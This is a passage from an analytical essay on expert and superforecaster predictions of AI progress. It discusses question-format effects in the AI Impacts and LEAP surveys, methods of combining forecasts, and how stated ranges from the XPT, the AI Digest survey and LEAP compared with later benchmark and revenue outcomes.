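One reply is that respondents understood the two questions as being about different events. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, list several ways this might have happened. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, people had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their answers later. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or thought about adoption despite the instruction not to.

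If this reply is right, each group of respondents could have given a sincere and even well-calibrated range for the event it had in mind. A reader would then need to know what each group had in mind, which the printed definition doesn't settle. The reply also can't explain the gap between the two formats, because both define the event in exactly the same words.

Another reply is that most respondents have little practice at this kind of forecast. They are experts in AI research, but only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when machines will become smarter than humans. Someone without a settled view has to form an answer on the spot, and may base it on details in the question, such as a list of years or a difficult job. Adamczewski notes that purists might then call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. If so, respondents may have no fixed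 80% range for the survey to record.

The inexperience explanation fits both gaps but is still a conjecture. If it is correct, the gaps should be smaller among researchers who have thought hard about timing, which an analyst could check with the survey's public data. Grace and colleagues suggest that training in mathematics may also help when they discuss an extreme case from another study. In that study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after they saw the odds of some rare events.

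AI Impacts deals with format effects by continuing to ask in several ways and combining the results. Its *FAQ* describes experts' predictions as inconsistent and unreliable, but argues that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses behind any policy. Combining formats stops a single wording from determining the result, but each format pushes everyone who receives it in the same direction, so these errors don't cancel out as independent ones would. The combined forecast of 24 years for tasks gives the two formats equal weight, and a third format could have changed it.

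In a question close to a third format, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gives a median of 19 years. This is near the answer for tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations, which may be a reason to trust the tasks question more. But the projection covers one area at a time and assumes a constant rate of progress, although most respondents thought progress had sped up.

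A cautious reader could take the lower bound from one question and the upper bound from the other, but the resulting range, 2028 to 2123, is too wide to help much with planning. The alternative is to choose the question that better describes the event one cares about, and to have much less confidence in its range than the stated 80%.

### From the answers to the published range

Like LEAP's researchers, AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers and averages the curves. It publishes the result as a curve that gives a probability for every year. Adamczewski processed the same 2023 answers differently, and the range changed considerably:

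| Answers used | How combined | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 50% date for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The range in the bottom row is 55 years wide, compared with 79 for tasks alone, even though it includes the much later answers about occupations. It also ends earlier than either of the other two ranges. The narrowing comes from using medians. Averaging the curves from the two rows above could not have produced the earlier end, because the averaged curve would reach 80% somewhere between 2110 and 2843.

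Five imaginary researchers show how this works. Suppose they give these probabilities that machines will have reached the milestone:

| | Five researchers' probabilities | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2048 | 0%, 1%, 20%, 60%, 95% | 20% | 35% |
| By 2103 | 10%, 25%, 80%, 100%, 100% | 80% | 63% |

The medians and the middle half of these answers match those in the reanalysis. The median doesn't depend on how far away the dissenters are, so it rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years. The average is affected by the dissenters at both ends, so it rises only from 35% to 63%. Like LEAP's median bounds, the narrower range based on the median leaves out much of the panel's disagreement.

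Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. Averaging the years does not work because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for when every occupation would be 10% likely to be automatable was about 508,000 years, compared with a median of 40 years. Some statisticians prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. That method fails here because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and their odds are zero or infinite.

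The choice of curve mattered much less for the combined forecast. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's three answers exactly but usually not all three. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. In one case, the respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the combined result barely changed. But a bad fit can greatly distort a single respondent's range, so comparisons of the widths of individual ranges should use the respondents' actual answers.

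The published charts also show a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. The interval indicates how precisely the sample measures the average opinion, but readers could mistake it for the experts' uncertainty about the date. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because they agreed more.

Most readers will see only one date anyway. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. To discourage this, Adamczewski proposes one range that covers both questions. But readers who see only that range, 2048–2103, won't learn how much the answers to the two questions differed.

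### Ranges that assume the event will happen

Some respondents may think that an event will never happen, and a range of dates can't express that belief. LEAP dealt with this in a round that closed in May 2026 by splitting its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

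In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave a range of dates, assuming this happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a middle estimate of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065.

It would be easy to read 2039–2065 as a range with a 50% chance of containing the date. But the 50% applies only within the 80%, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same multiplication gives the probability by each date:

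| Date | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| By 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Overall, the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, although the middle estimate in the report is 2050. A central 90% range would have no upper bound in this century, because 20% of the probability lies beyond 2100 or on "never". (These products are approximate, because each figure is a median across the panel.)

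The tasks question in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI assumes that science continues without major disruption. The survey has no question about how likely that is, so a reader can't multiply the forecast probabilities by the chance that the assumption holds. The reader has to treat the dates as somewhat too early for a world where disruption is possible, and how much too early depends on how likely the reader thinks wars and other disasters are.

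### Asking panelists what the panel will say

LEAP has its own panelists decide whether AGI has arrived, because no public record will show it. An earlier question that also relied on panelists' opinions led to a public dispute. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

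*Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the results, originally reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario. Critics objected online that the experts had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Two imaginary panelists, Ann and Ben, could both report that they expect an average of 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", yet disagree about how likely a majority is to choose it. Ann thinks there is a 23% chance of breakthroughs so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Ben is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Ann therefore gives a 23% chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and Ben gives no chance. With an average expected share of 23%, the probability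 of a majority could be anything from zero to almost 46%.

The question doesn't make clear that panelists should report an average. Ann might reasonably answer zero, which is both the most likely share and the median. A reader can't tell from the published figure whether the panelists meant the average, the most likely share or the median.

One of the survey's authors defended the question format because it lets the organisers reward accurate answers about something that no official source will settle. The same author argued that the results could be presented as probabilities if the report added that they concerned the "best matching" scenario. The institute nevertheless changed its report in December 2025 to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the rapid scenario comes closest.

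The AGI question avoids this problem. It asks for the probability of a definite event, that more than half the panel will agree, so the 80% is a probability, though one about the panel's opinion. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue about the definition for five years should answer 2050. Part of the width of 2039–2065 may be uncertainty about other experts' judgement, but how much can't be worked out from the published quartiles.

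### Comparing widths within one format

Format effects distort comparisons less when the answers share a format, provided that the format affects them all in roughly the same way. For example, AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical between rounds, and among people who got the fixed-probability format, the date for tasks moved significantly earlier between 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents to a 2019 follow-up expected AI to write a bestselling novel much sooner than the 2016 respondents had. That comparison is less reliable because, as AI Impacts points out, the follow-up reworded many of the questions, and wording alone can move dates by decades.

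The widths of ranges need the same care. In 2023 each respondent dated about four more specific milestones, such as folding laundry or proving publishable theorems, always in the same format, so an analyst can directly compare the 80% ranges from someone in the fixed-probability group. If the range for laundry is much narrower than the range for theorems, that respondent probably feels surer about laundry. But the record of economic forecasters gives little reason to assume that the laundry estimate is also more accurate when the events are many years away.

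Even within one format, the order can depend on how the analyst measures width. The median ranges for tasks and occupations, 5–50 years and 40–100 years, show this:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Width in years | 45 | 60 |
| Upper bound divided by lower bound | 10 | 2.5 |

The forecast for tasks looks more precise when ranges are measured in years, but the forecast for occupations looks more precise when they are measured as ratios. Ratios make sense if errors grow in proportion to the waiting time, but nobody can know whether they do for these milestones until enough of the forecast dates have passed. An analyst can mostly avoid the problem by comparing milestones with similar central dates, because both measures usually rank them in the same order.

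Comparisons across formats are even less reliable. For the tasks question, the fixed-probability answers give a median range 45 years wide. The fixed-year answers give a median range of 95 years if the analyst extends them with a gamma curve, or 150 years with a lognormal curve. An analyst who judged confidence by width would conclude that the fixed-probability group was two or three times as sure as the other, even though respondents were assigned to the groups at random.

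Ranges from different surveys are harder still to compare. Bengio's 90% range for human-level AI is 15 years wide, LEAP's 50% range for AGI is 26 years wide, and the fixed-probability 80% range for tasks is 45 years wide. The three definitions differ, and LEAP's range applies only if the panel agrees before 2100. Even if an analyst rescaled all three ranges to the same level, their widths would not indicate which central date is likely to be closest.

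## How stated ranges for AI progress fared once outcomes were known

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be compared with outcomes. When the forecasts are dates, analysts have to decide how to treat milestones that nobody has reached yet. Leaving these milestones out because they have no date to compare with the forecast makes good forecasts look bad.

### Why early scoring makes forecasts look too late

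Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert gives the same forecast for each of 100 milestones: a 90% interval of 4 to 25 years, with a median of 10. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an analyst who scores only the milestones already reached would find roughly this:

| Years since the forecast | Milestones reached | Share that came before the median date | Coverage of the 90% intervals |
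|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 25 | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 50 | 100% | 90% |
| 15 | 75 | 67% | 93% |
| 25 | 95 | 53% | 95% |

After four years, the only milestones reached are the five that arrived before the interval began, so coverage is zero. For the first ten years, every milestone in the sample has arrived before its median date, so the analyst will wrongly conclude that the expert underestimates the pace of progress. The five milestones that take longer than 25 years enter the sample last.

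An analyst can avoid this by including milestones that have not yet been reached and checking what probability the expert gave to each being reached by now. Questions about a score on a fixed date also avoid it, because they resolve on that date whatever the score is.

A weaker form of the problem remains when the question asks for the highest score by a given date, as many questions about AI do. The record can pass the forecast months early, but nobody can confirm that it fell short until the date arrives. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster scored their ten qualitative predictions for 2026 five months early, after deciding that one of them, that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had clearly failed. On inspection, that failure turned out to be less clear. The same forecaster's January predictions about software engineering already looked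 much too conservative with about ten months of the year left. Someone whose predictions look too bold in July has less reason to score them then, because AI may still catch up by December.

### The 2016 survey after six and a half years

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI, notes that respondents expected many milestones within a decade, so the outcomes would provide evidence about how reliable individual experts are. Levermore (2023) scored the median forecasts for 32 of these milestones, using the years by which respondents gave a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each being reached.

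The survey called a task feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of choosing to, so Levermore compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what labs had publicly achieved a year after that date, by February 2023. Levermore judged that labs had reached ten milestones, though some were close calls, while the experts' probabilities implied about nine.

| Forecast chance of being feasible | Milestones | Reached |
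|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |

Scoring these forecasts early, by looking only at the ten milestones already reached, would have made the experts seem too cautious. Six of the ten, including writing good Python code and transcribing speech as well as humans, had a median date ten years after the survey and came more than three years early. That score would have left out four milestones that had not been reached by their median dates: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, mastering Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry.

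Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Levermore calls this fairly good, and notes that it would have been worse if the experts had put every date 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer. But someone who knew only that ten of the 32 events would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Levermore's method was somewhat harsh because it rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one the experts had stated.

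The experts may still have known which milestones would come sooner. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once, and the score worsened to 0.31. With the same rounding, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about 11% of shuffles score at least as well as the original forecasts. The experts' order was probably informative, but the evidence for this is modest.

The widths of the ranges would have helped much less. For 13 of the 32 milestones, the median answers were either 5, 10 and 15 years or 5, 10 and 20 years. Assembling any LEGO set and answering open-ended questions well had identical ranges, but by 2023 AI could do only the second. People tend to answer in round numbers, and the median of many round numbers is usually round too, so the panel's ranges differed too little for a reader to rank them.

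By the middle of 2026, the median dates for 28 of the 32 milestones had passed, up from eight when Levermore scored them. Scoring them all again would therefore provide much stronger evidence.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts for fixed dates are easier to check. *Language models surprised us* describes a 2021 contest in which the forecasting company Hypermind asked people to predict how language models would score on two tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, the best model at the time scored 44%. The forecasters expected 57% by June 2022, but the result was 68%, which they had rated extremely unlikely. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13% and missed by even more.

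The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise soon afterwards, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, exchanged arguments and answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They could change their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

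The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. One question was about QuALITY, a test of whether a model can answer questions about long passages. The last was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
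|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result deserves less weight than the others. Participants forecast the year AI would win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only because AI won early. If it had failed that year, the question would probably still be open, and the forecasters' caution would not have counted in their favor. But even without the Olympiad, the averages are only 12% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts.

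Three surprises on language tests are also weaker evidence than three independent surprises would be, because one unexpected improvement in language models could have raised all three scores. If the superforecasters' probabilities were right, the chance of all three outcomes would be about 0.14% with independent questions and 7% with outcomes as closely linked as possible. For the experts, the corresponding figures are 2% and 21%. The true figures lie in between, so the results count against the superforecasters more than against the experts.

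#### Whether the stated ranges held

Participants gave 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles for quantities, so the institute can check how often their 90% ranges contained the truth. Its summary of the results does not report this, or whether wider ranges had larger errors.

If the probabilities in the table are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, they partly show whether the forecasters' ranges contained the outcomes. An outcome lies above the 95% quantile, the top of a 90% range, only if the forecaster gave a result that high less than a 5% chance. The superforecasters' 90% ranges would have contained all three test scores but not the Olympiad result, and their 80% ranges would also have missed two of the test scores. The experts' 80% ranges would have contained all three test scores but not the Olympiad result. These are group figures, so the share of individual ranges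 that contained each outcome could be quite different.

One of the group's ranges failed early. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compared the superforecasters' forecasts about computing with estimates available in 2023. The amount of computation that a dollar could buy was already outside the 90% range for 2024. Some forecasters had misjudged current prices because they worked from old data, and so unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in future than it already did.

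The superforecasters also predicted that the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. As *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* points out, OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train in 2022. The forecasters could not have known about it because OpenAI did not announce the model until March 2023. GPT-4's cost was within their 90% range, which extended to $70 million, but a more expensive run could still happen in the remaining two years.

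About 30 superforecasters answered these computing questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that the group's 90% range runs from the median of their 5% quantiles to the median of their 95% quantiles. Like LEAP's median bounds, this range leaves out most of the disagreement between forecasters, so a pooled range might have contained the true figure.

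#### Experts closer on AI and further off on climate

The experts' advantage on AI does not show that they were better forecasters. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more of it:

| | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
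| CO₂ captured directly from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Perhaps experts generally expect their own field to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less so in climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to do slightly better than predicting no change but not better than extending the trend.

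### The AI Digest survey for 2025

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited forecasts for the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the answers from 421 people. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, while the 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI put that date at 2042.

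Participants could add an 80% range to each forecast, and a little over a third of them did. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome:

| Question | Level given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome | Coverage of 80% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
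| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

In total, 702 of the 906 ranges (77%) contained the truth, close to the stated 80%. The share was 81% for the five AI tests and 65% for revenue and public opinion. In Brown's surveys of professionals, only 33% of the 80% ranges contained the truth.

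The 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, though, and all the ranges for a question are checked against the same outcome. The people who chose to give ranges may also have been more careful than those who didn't. Still, the result shows that informed people can state ranges of about the right width for AI test results a year ahead. It also fits the record of economic forecasters, whose stated uncertainty was more reliable for short-term forecasts.

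Epoch AI's analysis doesn't give the widths, so it can't show directly whether wider ranges had larger errors. OSWorld and FrontierMath offer a hint. The median forecast for OSWorld was 12.6 percentage points too low, yet 86% of the ranges contained the result. The median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, yet only 77% did. Epoch AI observed that forecasters seemed quite unsure about OSWorld, so their ranges there may have been wider, as they should have been. (Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, and the coverage figure may belong to the earlier result.)

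The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate because errors in opposite directions offset each other. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered after.

The revenue forecasts also shared a starting point that made them too low. The survey gave the companies' combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given about $19 billion. The outdated figure explains part of the error, but most of it came from underestimating growth, since revenue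 rose almost fivefold in a year.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts

If accurate short-run forecasters shared a view of the long run, a reader could give their long-run ranges more weight. The XPT could test this directly because the same people answered short-run and long-run questions. The institute sorted them into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

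The AI Digest survey gave a similar result. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 also predicted higher scores on AI tests such as FrontierMath. Their predictions for the tests were slightly less accurate than those of people who gave later dates, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Accuracy on a few dozen questions is a noisy measure of skill, so a modest link could exist without showing up in either study. Even so, these results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to use next year's test scores as seed questions for forecasts of 2050. Two people can agree about how fast scores will rise but disagree about what the scores mean for the rest of the economy. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, when the institute can check whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years hold different views about the long run.

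### LEAP's forecasts against events in 2026

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, began in 2025, and AI systems have already reached the levels given in several of its forecasts. In a round that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the round closed. Because the forecast was for the best result, the 2026 figure can't be lower than 33%.

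A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that the set had only 15 hard problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was too low by about three. On a set this small, a model can appear to make years of expected progress in a month if a few of the problems suit it.

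In another round, participants forecast the longest software tasks that AI could complete by the end of 2026. METR, which measures AI abilities, rates tasks by how long a human expert needs for them and reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

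That result had already passed the public's median. The experts' median will also be too low if the record rises by at least 10% over the remaining seven months. This seems very likely, since the record had doubled in less than three weeks, but the final figure won't be known until the end of December.

Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median forecast for the FrontierMath score in 2030 was 75%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. A system that can solve nearly all of the hardest problems can almost certainly solve three-quarters of the easier ones, so scores have very probably reached the median forecast four years early. The experts' ranges may still have contained the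 outcome. A calibrated panel's median is too low half the time, and an expert who expected 75% could have put the upper bound of a 90% range close to 100%.

### What one surprising event can show

LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. They gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2030. In November 2026, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

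The event happening doesn't refute the panel's 20% forecast, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. A reader who had thought 20% and 60% equally likely to be the right figure should now consider 60% three times as likely as 20%, which leaves a one-in-four chance that the panel was right.

The result is more surprising because it came so early. If the chance of success had been the same every month, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 would mean only about a 5% chance by November 2026. But the bias of early scoring applies here too. The forecasts about events up to 2030 that people can discuss in 2026 are mostly those where something happened early, and this one would not be under discussion if no Millennium problem had been solved.

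A fair test would collect many forecasts of about 20%, including those for events that never happened. If a calibrated panel gave each of ten independent events a 20% chance, two would occur on average, and five or more would occur only about 3% of the time. Questions about AI are far from independent, so the test would need many more than ten.

The way a milestone is defined can also delay judgment of a forecast. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI could prove and generate theorems worthy of top journals by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that 2066 was much too late. But it doesn't fully meet the milestone, which also required AI to come up with the theorems, because Riemann stated the hypothesis himself in 1859.

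### Misses that mostly point the same way

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI tests. Forecasts in the Hypermind contest, the XPT and LEAP were too low, as were the AI Digest forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. But the AI Digest's median for SWE-Bench Verified was seven points too high, and experts in 2016 overestimated progress on laundry and Angry Birds.

The direction of the errors affects how a reader should correct the ranges. If uncertainty follows a bell curve, the XPT superforecasters' probabilities imply that the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY results were about 1.3, 1.5 and 0.8 standard deviations above their central forecasts. Widening the ranges by a quarter would account for errors of that size, but all three results would still be above the central forecasts. Raising the forecasts by 1.2 standard deviations would put all three results within 0.4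 standard deviations of the centre.

Suppose a panel's ranges are the right width but are centered 1.2 standard deviations too low. Its 90% ranges will then contain the truth 67% of the time. An analyst could restore 90% coverage by shifting the ranges up without widening them, or by leaving them centered where they are and making them about one and a half times as wide.

It is hard to know how far to shift, though. A correction based on the XPT's AI questions would have worsened its climate forecasts, which needed to move the other way. The AI Digest's participants had seen two more years of progress, and an upward shift would have improved their forecasts for Cybench and revenue but worsened the one for SWE-Bench Verified. The announcement of a single model moved FrontierMath forecasts from too low to slightly too high. A year later, the forecasts of LEAP's experts were still too low, so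 the right correction depends on who is answering as well as when.

Whether bias upsets a ranking by width depends on whether the bias grows with the width of the range. If every forecast is too low by the same multiple of its own width, the widest ranges still have the largest errors and the ranking holds. If the bias is unrelated to width, it affects the narrowest ranges most, as the earlier calculation with a shared bias showed. The AI Digest results give some evidence that width did not keep up with error. Coverage was 87% on SWE-Bench Verified but 58% on revenue, so the revenue ranges were not wide enough to reflect the larger errors. Luck could account for much of this difference, though, because one year's revenue is a single outcome.

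None of this evidence comes from forecasts that look decades ahead, where the same underestimation could matter most. XPT participants also gave 90% ranges for the arrival of an advanced AI system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and a range of 2035 to 2120, while the experts gave a median of 2046 and a range of 2029 to 2097. If forecasters underestimate AI in general, both ranges should start earlier. If they underestimate only how quickly AI companies can raise scores on particular tests, the ranges may not need to shift. An arrival before 2029 would count as a miss for both groups, and neither group can score a hit until its range begins.
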